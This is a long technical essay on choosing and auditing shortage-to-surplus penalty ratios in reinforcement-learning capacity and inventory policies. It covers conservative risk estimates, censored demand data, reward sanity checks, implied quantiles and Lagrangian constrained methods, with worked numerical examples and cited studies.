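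Uneven caution can also make people less safe. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but scientists overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B will push manufacturers towards A, the more dangerous chemical. Such errors are likely because the least understood risks leave the most room for cautious assumptions.

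Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the expected risk. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, roughly a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000. People who fear cancer more than other deaths can give cancer deaths more weight when they compare costs and benefits. For a capacity policy, the equivalent is an unbiased forecast and a penalty ratio that everyone can see.

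Defenders of cautious estimates reply that a "best estimate" is not neutral either. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of a divided expert committee wrote for those who shared this view, points out that any rule for choosing a number under uncertainty implies some judgment about how bad it is to overestimate compared with underestimating. A traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take no time or 20 minutes won't allow 10, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it.

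The appendix also argues mathematically that the mean of an uncertain risk is usually far above the median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. If the median estimate is $X$ and the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is about $14X$ and the 90th percentile about $19X$. A number that looks very cautious may then be close to the expected risk, while a typical "best estimate" is much too low. Calculating the mean requires studying the pessimistic possibilities first. The appendix therefore argues against relying on safety margins that officials add at the end, since an official who has seen only a central estimate doesn't know what the margin has to cover.

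This answers part of the objection. The multiplication by 32 still holds, because it starts from twice the *expected* value of each factor, however long the tail is. But for scientists who use 90th percentiles, the compounding depends on how uncertain each factor is. Five such choices give about 4.5 times the expected risk when each standard error is a factor of 10, and about 26 times when it is a factor of 2. Stacked caution distorts most when each step is only moderately uncertain.

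The airport example supports the decision to leave early, which doesn't require overstating the length of the queue. A traveller who exaggerates the queue and then allows extra time has added two margins. The appendix acknowledges that uneven caution can put risks in the wrong order, and suggests additional central estimates for ranking them. Both sides want officials to see the range of uncertainty. They disagree mainly about which scientific model to use when several are plausible and nobody can assign a probability to each.

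It is harder to tell whether the agency's estimates were too high. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, all the re-evaluations proposed up to then lowered the estimates, generally about tenfold. The appendix argues that this is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because researchers had put much more effort into testing whether risks were lower than assumed than whether they were higher, and a search in one direction will mostly find errors in that direction. Finkel had already challenged the critics in 1989 in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, and the appendix cites him for the view that their claims were more exaggerated than the estimates.

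### What records leave out

Checking a ratio against past data is also difficult, because the policy in use at the time affected what was recorded. When a shop sells out, its records show sales but not how many more people wanted to buy. In the running example, a service that holds 100 units and records only what it delivers will record average demand as 92 when it is actually 100. If an analyst drops the hours with a shortage because they are unreliable, the error gets worse, because the remaining hours have lower demand and average 84.

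If a policy learns from such records, each underestimate can lead to a larger one. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner which mixes reliable older data with new data from hours without a shortage will always underestimate mean demand, so it will drift downwards even if it starts at the right level. Suppose the service sets its capacity to the average of the old and new data, weighted equally. Capacity starts at 100 units, falls to 92 and then 89, and settles at about 88, which is too low in nearly three quarters of all hours.

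They correct for this by estimating each hidden shortfall from the forecast and its uncertainty, then penalizing the policy for that amount. In simulations based on Alibaba's records, their complete system reduced the loss of service by up to half compared with other methods. The correction assumes that unobserved demand follows a normal distribution, and true demand was available for the simulations only because the original system had enough capacity to record it.

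More data of the same kind may not help. Han and colleagues point out that each past period gives information only about demand below the stock held at the time. They cite an earlier proof that, for any learning method, there are cases in which hidden demand leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Whether the data are adequate depends on whether past stock was often above the levels that the best policy would use. A retailer that has never stocked more than 110 units can't tell from its sales whether 126 or 150 would be better. If the penalty was too low in the past, today's estimate of demand can therefore be too low, and the margin will then be too small even if the designer now writes the correct ratio.

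Ample capacity, by contrast, makes the record of demand more complete. If a service holds 151 units and logs how many it uses, the log captures nearly all of its demand, so an engineer can calculate how often 126 would have been too few. The larger margin provides this information but leaves more units idle. If the log records only failures, however, a month without failures at 177 units does not show whether 150 would have been enough.

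Even a complete usage log contains little information about the harm a shortage causes. At 151 units, the service falls short about four times a month, usually by only a few units. Its operator may know the distribution of demand very well and still not know whether customers would tolerate a shortage of 20 units or leave for a competitor. The penalty of 9 that justified the margin then goes unchecked, because the margin prevents the larger shortages that would test it. Lowering capacity for a while would produce some evidence, but it would expose customers to more shortages.

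## How can designers tell an intended margin from an excess one?

A service that holds 140 units against an average demand of 100 may be meeting its owner's needs. It may also be following a reward that overstates the cost of a shortage, or training may have missed the best policy for a sound reward. To tell these cases apart, a designer can first audit the reward without looking at any policy, then audit the policy against the reward it trained on. Checking only the policy can miss errors that cancel out, as when a designer lowers the penalty ratio to offset exploration noise.

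### Eight checks on the reward

Knox and colleagues based eight sanity checks on the faults they found in rewards for driving. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning. The right-hand column shows how each check applies to a capacity reward.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for spare units, meant as a hint, changes the best capacity |
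| Wrong order of preference | A day with a long outage scores higher than a day with some idle servers |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | The best policy runs short far more often than the operator would accept |
| Learnable loophole | Switching everything off scores higher than serving customers |
| Missing attribute | Idle units carry no charge |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms both include the refund to customers |
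| Trial-and-error tuning | Someone adjusted a weight until the number of servers looked right |
| Incomplete description | Nobody recorded the discount factor or the length of a time step |

The last check matters because a reader can't work out the best margin without knowing the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end a run. In the earlier stock example, the best margin depended on the discount factor. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave all four details.

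To find a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a record of the unwanted behaviour, editing the behaviour out with as few other changes as possible, and calculating the reward for both versions. If the original has the higher reward, the reward function encourages the behaviour. This is easy for capacity because engineers can usually replay recorded demand.

Suppose a policy trained with a shortage-to-surplus penalty ratio of 9 holds 140 units, and an engineer recalculates a year of records as if it had held 130. The average hourly penalty falls from 42 to 36, so the reward does not justify the last ten units. If a forgotten multiplier had raised the ratio in the code to 45, the same reduction in capacity would have raised the penalty from 48 to 57. The record has to be long because holding less capacity lowers the penalty in any single quiet hour.

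### Which outcomes earn the same reward?

The check on risk tolerance is the most useful one for a penalty ratio. It compares a safe outcome $B$ with a gamble that ends either well, in outcome $C$, or badly, in outcome $A$. With $G$ for the total reward of an outcome, Knox and colleagues solve

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

for $p$, the chance of success at which the gamble and the safe outcome earn the same on average. They then ask whether people would accept that gamble.

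For example, suppose a reward subtracts 1 for each unit held, used or idle, and 9 for each missing unit. The safe choice is to keep 20 extra units running for an hour, which gives −20. Switching them off gives 0 if nobody needs them and −180 if customers need all 20. If $p$ is the probability that nobody needs them, the two choices have the same expected reward when $-20 = -180\,(1-p)$, so $1-p$ is 1/9, or about 11%.

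The designer can now ask the operator whether they would switch off 20 units if there were an 11% chance of leaving 20 units of demand unserved. An operator who would accept at most a 1% chance needs a charge of 100 for each missing unit. Most people will find this question easier to answer than a request for a penalty ratio.

Designers can test the shape of the penalty by repeating the question for shortages of other sizes. With a penalty for each missing unit, the answer is 11% whether 5 or 40 units are switched off. With a flat penalty of 100 for any hour with a shortage, switching off 5 units increases the expected reward if the risk of a shortage is below 5%, while switching off 40 does so if the risk is below 40%. The flat penalty therefore permits eight times as much risk for the larger shortage, the reverse of what most operators want.

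The two driving rewards that had passed the simpler comparison between a crash and a parked car failed this test. The test also reveals that in *Learning to Remember*, a study of automatic scaling at small computing sites, the agent chooses its own target for processor use from 30, 50, 70 or 90%. A quarter of the reward's weight goes to efficient processor use, and the agent gets full marks for efficiency whenever use is within ten percentage points of that target.

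Running at 30% can therefore earn as much reward as running at 90%, as long as requests stay fast, even though it takes about three times as many copies of the service for the same load. No other term penalizes the number of copies, only changes to it. The designers did this deliberately, to stop the agent and the underlying Kubernetes autoscaler from working against each other. The trained agent did use 75% fewer copies over time than KEDA, a standard event-driven autoscaler, but an operator would be wrong to read the 25% weight as a penalty on idle copies.

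### Scoring a reward against people's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such comparisons into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder says which outcome in each pair is better, and the designer calculates which one earns more reward. The coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

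where $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1.

In their own example, a car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that crashes on one trip in ten therefore earns 4 on average and ranks above staying parked, though a sensible person would rank it below. The other five of the six pairs are ranked as that person would rank them, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

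An outcome can be a mixture of good and bad runs, as it is here. Capacity rewards need such mixtures because the value of a margin only shows over many hours. Suppose a manager sees a year's results for capacities of 100, 113, 126 and 147 units in the running example. If the true ratio is 9, the correct ranking from best to worst is 126, 113, 147, 100. A reward with a ratio of 99 ranks them 147, 126, 113, 100, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. A ratio of 19 swaps only 113 and 147 in the correct ranking, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

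Every ratio between about 5 and 10 scores a perfect 1 on these four options, so the best capacity could still be anywhere from about 119 to 127 units. Asking the manager to compare 120 with 130 as well would raise the lower limit on the ratio to about 8. A designer learns most from pairs of options that plausible rewards rank differently.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the coefficient. Adding a potential-based term doesn't change it either, if both outcomes in a pair start from the same situation. Neither change affects the best policy, so the coefficient gives no false alarm in these cases.

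Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid world with food and water that Booth and colleagues had used. The practitioners picked the reward that produced better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. But the preferences used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's true measure of success, so they contained no human error. The researchers also did not account for the time it takes to collect preferences.

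In that small world, coefficients based on 12 varied runs closely tracked those based on 1,200. A larger task may need more. In the spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues, which used the same coefficient, an expert judged 148 pairs of video clips. If a manager ranks outcomes by what looks good in a report instead of by their real costs, a bad reward will get a high coefficient.

### Counting shortages

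If the reward passes, the quickest test of the policy is to count how often it runs short. Under the critical-ratio formula, the best policy for a ratio of 9 falls short in one minus 0.9, or 10%, of hours. The policy that holds 140 units falls short in only 2.3%. For a shortage rate $s$, the implied ratio is

$$r = \frac{1-s}{s},$$

which is about 43 here, although the reward sets the ratio at 9.

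An auditor should report the average penalty alongside the jump from 9 to 43, because the penalty rises much less, from 35 to 42 an hour.

The count is imprecise when shortages are rare. With 23 shortages in 1,000 independent hours, the implied ratio could plausibly be between about 28 and 64. The range is wider in practice, because one busy afternoon can produce several shortages in a row. At a ratio of 99, a policy that holds exactly the right amount still has a 37% chance of going 100 hours without a shortage, so a run like that is weak evidence that a policy holds too much.

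*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) models sales records that are capped at the stock level but include a flag for each stockout. The auditor needs only these flags for this test, even though they are not enough to estimate how much demand went unserved.

An overall shortage rate can also hide errors in both directions. Suppose demand has the same distribution all day, but the policy holds 118 units in the morning and 143 in the afternoon. It falls short in about 18% of morning hours and 1.6% of afternoon hours, which averages to the intended 10%. These rates imply penalty ratios of about 4 and 62, and the average penalty is 17% above the minimum.

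### Inverting each decision

An auditor can calculate which quantile of forecast demand each decision covers. If $F_t$ is the forecast distribution for hour $t$ and the policy holds $q_t$, this *implied quantile* is $F_t(q_t)$. A policy that follows a single penalty ratio should stay near one quantile as the forecast changes.

Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, compared the stock levels chosen by an ordering policy with a forecast of demand. They used weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, covering 32,768 combinations of product and shop. Deliveries took four to six weeks. They used a separate neural network to forecast total demand over the delivery period. For each order, they added the stock on hand to the stock on its way, then looked up which quantile of the forecast the total reached.

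The policy used a lower quantile when the shop was likely to run out before the order arrived. This was a sensible response, though it looks like an error by the simple formula. Alvo and colleagues assumed that customers who find an empty shelf leave, and the formula tends to set the target too high when sales are lost.

Their comparison with simpler rules supports this reading. When customers left, the learned policy earned up to 22% more than the best quantile rule, and the plain newsvendor rule ordered far too much. An auditor who treated the newsvendor formula as the correct answer there would have marked down the better policy. When customers waited instead, all the quantile rules came within 5% of a strong benchmark.

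### When the implied ratio misleads

When stock carries over, an optimal policy's implied ratio can differ from the penalty ratio even if customers wait. In the earlier example with penalties of 9 and 1, a purchase price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best target is 116 units. That policy runs short about 21% of the time, so its implied ratio is 3.7 rather than 9. The auditor should use the critical ratio for the actual problem, with the purchase price and discount included.

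Leftover stock can also exceed the target, and the policy then orders nothing. From such a period, an auditor can infer only that the target was no higher than the stock on hand. Alvo and colleagues recorded an implied quantile of zero whenever the policy ordered nothing, because the equation has no solution then. An auditor who averaged those zeros with the other quantiles would conclude that the policy was less cautious than it is.

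A reward that charges a flat amount for each violation has no fixed penalty ratio to recover. With the earlier charges of 1 for each unit held and 1,000 for any hour with a shortage, the best capacity is 149 units, which implies a ratio of about 140. Under the same reward, the implied ratio is about 300 when the standard deviation of demand is 10, and about 60 when it is 40. An implied ratio that falls as demand becomes more uncertain can be a sign of a flat charge, and the policy may still be good.

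The auditor's forecast may also be wrong. If the true standard deviation of demand is 31 instead of 20, then 140 units is the right capacity for a ratio of 9. An auditor who assumed 20 would calculate an implied ratio of 43 and wrongly find an excess. The auditor can catch this error by counting shortages, because the service would run short in about 10% of hours instead of the predicted 2.3%.

Designers can also count shortages in both the training simulator and operation. If the policy runs short 10% of the time in the simulator but 2.3% of the time in use, it learned the penalty ratio correctly, but the simulated demand was higher or more variable than real demand. The designer should then check the training data before changing the reward or the learning method.

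### Comparing the policy with better ones

When no simple formula fits, the designer can compare the learned policy with the optimal policy for the same reward, using a version of the problem small or regular enough to solve. Alvo and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of inventory problem where the optimal cost, or a bound on it, was known. In each, the method's average cost was within 0.35% of that optimum or bound.

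They trained by calculating directly how small changes in each order would affect the total cost, so the method needed no random moves. In an earlier study, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method produced costs 3.0 to 6.7% above the optimum on six small problems, even with the best of 250 combinations of training settings for each problem. A designer can learn roughly how large an error to expect from training alone by first running a method on a version of the problem that can be solved exactly.

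The next best comparison is with a good simple rule, which in the running example is to hold 126 units. With exploration switched off, the rule's average penalty under the policy's own reward is 35, compared with 42 for the policy, which holds 140 units. Suppose that exploration during training added random noise to the capacity, with a standard deviation of 24. If the designer adds the same noise to both, the average penalty is 55 for the policy and 62 for the rule.

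The reversal is good evidence that the policy learned to protect itself against its own exploration, as the power-plant agents did. If the policy loses to the rule both with and without noise, it has not learned the task well. If it beats the rule in both conditions and still holds more capacity, the rule may not account for something, such as a pattern in demand that the policy can predict.

The comparison rule has to be one that an operator would really use. Khilji and colleagues retested a learned cloud controller that received its measurements ten seconds late. It beat the simulator's own threshold rule by 965 cost units, but it beat a rule built to match the standard Kubernetes autoscaler by only 23. The simulator's rule had swung between the smallest and largest numbers of copies because it reacted to old measurements, whereas the Kubernetes-style rule waits before removing copies.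 Without the delay, the Kubernetes-style rule beat the learned controller by about 32 units.

An audit's result also depends on whether the policy keeps learning during the test. That controller normally learns while it operates. When Khilji and colleagues froze it after training, its cost without any delay rose from 204 to 609, and with the delay it went from beating the threshold rule by 965 units to losing by 234. A test of the frozen version therefore doesn't measure how the version an operator would deploy performs.

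### Inferring the ratio from past decisions

The same inversion can recover a penalty ratio that nobody wrote down from human decisions. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) studied how much operating-room time a hospital reserved for 258 heart operations. Reserving too little (under-action) made the schedule overrun, and reserving too much (over-action) left the room idle.

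Reservations averaged 338 minutes, while operations averaged 367. About 63% of operations overran. Estimated directly from that rate, the ratio of the overrun penalty to the idle-time penalty is 0.37/0.63, or about 0.6. The hospital seemed to treat an idle minute as considerably worse than a minute of overrun.

Olivares and colleagues list three problems with this quick estimate. It comes with no margin of error, it doesn't account for staff foreseeing that some operations will take longer, and it assumes the same costs for every case. Their fuller method estimates the distribution of each operation's length from the patient, the surgeon and the procedure. It then finds the ratio under which each reservation would have been optimal, and relates those ratios to the type of case.

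The typical ratio was again about 0.6, but it varied widely. It was lower for operations with several procedures and higher for emergencies, perhaps because emergencies use staff and rooms that would otherwise be on standby, so idle time costs less.

Other research had suggested that an overrun costs about 75% more than idle time, which would make the ratio 1.75. Olivares and colleagues therefore considered whether the hospital had underestimated how long operations would take. If its forecasts were 20% too low, a figure based on earlier studies, the same reservations imply a ratio of about 2. If the ratio was 1.75, the forecasts must have been about 15% too low.

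Some details point to a forecasting error. Operations with several procedures overran 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for simpler ones, which suggests overconfidence about difficult cases. Emergencies overran less often, possibly because surgeons understate the length of routine operations to get them onto the schedule and have less reason to do that in an emergency. Still, the reservations themselves fit either explanation.

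### Caution or a mistaken forecast?

The difficulty is easy to see in the running example. If a policy's forecast is too high by $b$ units, its margin above the true average is

$$b + z\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of demand and $z$ depends on the penalty ratio. A margin of 40 units could come from a correct forecast and a ratio of 43, since $0 + 2 \times 20 = 40$. It could equally come from a ratio of 9 and a forecast that is 14.4 units too high, since $14.4 + 1.28 \times 20$ is also 40. Any number of observations at the same $\sigma$ will fit both.

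Designers can separate the two explanations by observing the policies at a different $\sigma$. If the standard deviation falls to 5 at night, the policy with the high ratio should cut its margin to 10 units, while the one with the high forecast should still hold about 21. Olivares and colleagues note that they could have separated the explanations in the same way if uncertainty had differed between cases, but they found no significant differences among their operations.

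Even this test can't detect every mistaken belief. If the policy always overestimates the standard deviation by 56%, its margins will be 40 and 10, the same as if the ratio were 43.

Economists have faced the same ambiguity in published forecasts. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes that predicting too much and too little growth are equally bad, rejected rationality for nearly 30% of the forecasters. When the test allowed one error to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce.

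Only a modest asymmetry was necessary, with forecasts that were too high penalized more than those that were too low. This makes caution a plausible explanation, but it does not prove that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that tests on so few forecasts can easily miss real mistakes. They also prove that a forecasting error and an asymmetric loss can offset each other, so that the standard test detects neither.

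The method comes from *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005), which assumes that the forecasts are rational and solves for the asymmetry that would explain them. Applying it to official forecasts of G7 budget deficits changed the results of the usual tests. The remaining question is whether a single asymmetry can explain the errors under all the conditions the forecaster knew about.

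A capacity policy with a constant penalty ratio should run short at the same rate whatever information was available when it made each decision. If it runs short in 2.3% of hours regardless of the day or time, a high ratio could explain its margin. No single ratio can produce a policy that runs short in 18% of morning hours and 1.6% of afternoon hours.

An auditor could check hundreds of such conditions, and some will be uninformative or unsuitable. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) gives a statistical procedure for choosing among them.

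### Retraining at different ratios

Unlike an economist studying forecasters, a designer can change the penalty and retrain the policy. Different faults then produce different results. The table covers five explanations of the running example. All but the first lead to 140 units at a ratio of 9. The calculations assume that the policy has information about how uncertain demand is, and that exploration noise is equally likely to raise or lower capacity.

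| Explanation | Capacity when trained at ratio 1 | At ratio 9 | At ratio 99 | Margin at ratio 9 when the standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100 | 126 | 147 | 6 |
| A hidden term multiplies the ratio by 4.8 | 119 | 140 | 157 | 10 |
| Forecast 14 units too high | 114 | 140 | 161 | 21 |
| Standard deviation overestimated by 56% | 100 | 140 | 173 | 10 |
| Exploration noise with standard deviation 24 | 100 | 140 | 173 | 31 |

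Training once with equal penalties is especially informative. With normal demand, a policy trained at this ratio of 1 should hold 100 units, the average demand, even if there is exploration noise or an exaggerated standard deviation. If it holds 114 or 119, the designer should look for a high forecast or a hidden term. The designer can use the last column to tell those two apart, and to tell noise from an exaggerated standard deviation.

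Recalculating the reward on finished runs can't do any of this. *Learning to Remember* rescored its recorded runs with different reward weights. Varying the weight on fast responses by up to 50% in either direction moved its own agent's average reward by 0.449, and varying the weight on processor efficiency by the same proportion moved it by 0.230.

These figures measure how sensitive the *scores* are, but the recorded behaviour never changed. Similarly, if the service in the running example holds 126 units, rescoring its record at ratios of 3 and 99 gives average penalties of about 30 and 117, while capacity stays at 126. Policies retrained at those ratios should hold about 113 and 147 units.

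Alvo and colleagues, by contrast, retrained every policy that had adjustable parameters at each of seven average shortage penalties, from 2 to 19 times the holding cost. Retraining let them show that the learned policy's advantage over the quantile rules shrank as the penalty rose. If they had trained the policy once and scored it at all seven penalties, a smaller advantage at a high penalty might only have meant that the policy had been trained for a different penalty.

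A retrained sweep should keep the other training settings fixed, since changing the learning rate or exploration can also change capacity. It also needs several random seeds at each ratio. With only one run per ratio, a designer could easily mistake variation between seeds, like the extremes in Zhang and colleagues' cloud benchmark, for an effect of the penalty.

The next table lists the likely causes of each test result. Several faults can be present at once, so the designer should repeat the tests after correcting one.

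| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The reward ranks outcomes differently from the stakeholders, and the policy is close to the best one for that reward | Wrong reward |
| The listed penalties look right, but recalculating past records with less capacity lowers the reward | Hidden term or multiplier in the reward, if the records match real demand |
| The reward passes, and the policy loses to a good rule without exploration noise but beats it with noise | Insurance against exploration |
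| The reward passes, and the policy loses to a good rule with and without noise | Too little training or an unsuitable method |
| Shortages occur at the intended rate in the simulator but less often in operation | Training demand too high or too variable |
| The overall shortage rate is right but differs predictably between hours | Missing or unused information about demand |
| The implied ratio rises when demand becomes less uncertain | Flat charge, high forecast, fixed margin or exploration noise |
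| A policy retrained with equal penalties still holds much more than average demand | Hidden term in the reward or high forecast |
| Capacity stays the same at every ratio after retraining | Capacity available only in large blocks, or failure to learn from the penalty |
| The reward passes, and the policy is close to the optimum under realistic demand | Intended margin |

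## What can replace a guessed penalty weight?

Retraining a policy at several penalty ratios shows how it responds to each, but somebody still has to choose a ratio. Designers who cannot say how heavily to penalise a missing unit have several alternatives, each of which requires a different judgement.

| Approach | What the designer has to supply | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average shortages | The limit and a step size for training | A limit that is too strict brings the excess margin back |
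| Limit on the chance of a shortage | An acceptable risk and the shape of demand | Extreme demand may be commoner than assumed |
| Allowance for errors in a learned model | A limit and a measure of the model's uncertainty | The margin stays large where data are scarce |
| Measurable outcomes and a built-in ordering rule | A weight between the outcomes | The weight may not match real costs |
| Separate forecast and decision | A forecast of the whole distribution and a ratio | One quantile may not suit decisions with lasting effects |
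| Written reward treated as evidence | The conditions in which the designer tested the reward | Cautious planning adds a margin of its own |

### Setting a limit instead of a price

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit on shortages and the policy learns to minimize its other costs within that limit. For the running example, the goal could be to hold as few spare units as possible while keeping the average shortfall to 0.95 units an hour. The usual method combines the two into one penalty,

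$$\text{average spare units} + \lambda\,(m - d),$$

where $m$ is the average number of missing units, $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the update as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(m - d)\big),$$

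where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while shortages exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 1, the step size is 2, and the policy reaches the best capacity for each multiplier before the next update.

| Update | Multiplier before | Capacity | Average missing units | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 7.98 | 1.0 + 2 × (7.98 − 0.95) = 15.1 |
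| 2 | 15.1 | 131 | 0.54 | 15.1 + 2 × (0.54 − 0.95) = 14.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 130 | 0.57 | 14.2 + 2 × (0.57 − 0.95) = 13.5 |

The multiplier jumps up in one step and then drifts down. After ten updates it is still slightly above 10. It eventually settles at 9, with a capacity of 126 units.

### The multiplier is a penalty weight

The final multiplier equals the penalty ratio that would have led to the same capacity. Once $\lambda$ stops changing, the combined penalty is 1 for each spare unit and $\lambda$ for each missing one, and the limit only subtracts a constant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The limit determines the value that training finds for the multiplier.

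The next table shows the result of different limits when the true ratio is 9.

| Limit on average missing units | Final multiplier | Capacity | Average true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3 | 113 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 126 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 131 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 144 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 580 | 158 | 59 |

A limit of 0.1 missing units an hour is right only if a missing unit costs about 69 times as much as a spare one. Arrow, Harris and Marschak raised the same objection in 1951 to planners who picked a probability of running out. Designers who use a limit should therefore check whether they would defend the final multiplier as a price.

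The multiplier implied by a fixed limit also changes with conditions. If the standard deviation of demand doubles to 40, a limit of 0.95 leads to a multiplier of about 17, although a missing unit does no more harm than before. If spare units triple in price, the policy still holds 126 units, although 113 would now be best.

Some limits are impossible to meet. If the service can never hold more than 120 units, the average shortfall is at least 1.7 units, so under any lower limit the multiplier rises at every update. The policy then runs at full capacity all the time, even in quiet hours when spare units barely reduce the average shortfall. In Golla and colleagues' task-offloading study, no policy could meet the original targets. For a constrained version of PPO, they replaced those targets with the rates of late tasks under the exact optimum, which guaranteed that a solution existed, but few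 designers know the optimum in advance.

Zamir and Hou (2026), in *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, address a related case, in which a very tight limit forces an action however expensive the resource is. They cap the multiplier, but the cap is the maximum penalty weight for breaking the limit, so somebody still has to choose that weight.

### Overshoot

A real policy doesn't reach the best capacity between multiplier updates. In the running example with a step size of 1, a policy that adapts fully each time brings the multiplier up to 9 without exceeding 9. If the policy moves only a quarter of the way towards the best capacity each time, shortages keep raising the multiplier while the policy catches up. The multiplier peaks at about 17 and capacity reaches about 130 units before both start to fall.

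The multiplier falls slowly because shortages can't drop below zero, so each update can lower it by at most the step size times the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and a step size of 2, that is 0.2 per update, whereas the first update of an untrained policy adds almost 16. Strict limits therefore make an overshoot last longer, and an engineer who stops training too early will deploy a policy that provisions more capacity than even the strict limit requires.

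*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained the overshoot in terms of control engineering. The standard update adds up all past violations, so it reacts late and keeps reacting after they stop. The paper added one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast it is changing. These terms damped the swings on simulated robots but gave the designer two more settings to choose.

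Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that those settings rarely transfer well between tasks. Their method estimates the disturbance that is driving costs up or down and compensates for it. It also starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, so an untrained policy doesn't cause a huge jump in the multiplier. On standard test tasks it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. Methods score well on these tests by staying within the limit, so the results provide little evidence about how much unnecessary caution remains.

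Another variant learns a separate multiplier for each situation, which could suit a service that is at risk only in the afternoon. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a neural network that produces the multipliers can over-penalize safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. A capacity policy would then run extra servers in ordinary hours that look like busy ones.

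When a policy has only one or two adjustable numbers, designers can avoid overshoot. *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (2026) finds the multiplier by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the policy meets the limit without a penalty, the multiplier is zero.

### Constrained methods on operations problems

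In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), learned multipliers led to fewer and smaller violations than any of the fixed weights tested. However, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that results are highly sensitive to the multiplier and that there is no general intuition for choosing its best value.

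Multipliers can also fail by allowing too many violations. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that decide how long to wait before their next action, with a limit of 1% on predicted violations. On a simulated pendulum, the best version violated its safety rule about 8% of the time and the final version 43%, and results varied greatly between training runs. On another task, the final policies often failed and ended the run early, but the average used for the limit did not capture these failures.

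*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five constrained methods on nine operations problems and compared the results with exact solutions. Two add a multiplier to an existing algorithm (TRPO or DDPG), and the other three enforce limits in other ways. The table gives results for a supply chain over 30 days and for five generators over 24 hours.

| Method | Supply chain, profit | Generators, cost | Generators, violation score |
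|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 11,266 | 197,258 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | 7,599 | 236,989 | 8.6 |
| CPO | 7,303 | 236,553 | 5.6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 7,198 | 218,334 | 9.2 |
| P3O | 1,499 | 556,101 | 0 |
| DDPG with multiplier | −4,858 | 337,153 | 108 |

All five methods stayed within the supply chain's limits, but the best earned about two thirds of the possible profit and the worst lost money. The only method with no violations on the generators cost 2.8 times as much as the exact solution. Meeting a limit is therefore weak evidence that a policy has the right margin.

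The limits in the generator problem cover physical rules, such as how quickly a plant can change its output, but the reward still penalizes unmet demand. A designer who uses a constrained method throughout may therefore still have to guess the shortage penalty.

### Limiting the chance of a shortage

A *chance constraint* limits how often something may go wrong. Cloud providers can use one because they *oversubscribe*, meaning they promise more computing power than they own and assume that customers won't all use their full share at once. Promising too much slows down everyone's programs, while promising too little leaves machines idle.

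Wang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *COIN*, a method from Microsoft, train a policy on records of how much of their reservations customers really used. The policy has to keep the chance of exceeding the resource limit below a chosen risk $\delta$. If use is normally distributed, this becomes a simple limit on *average* use,

$$\text{average use} \le g - z\sigma,$$

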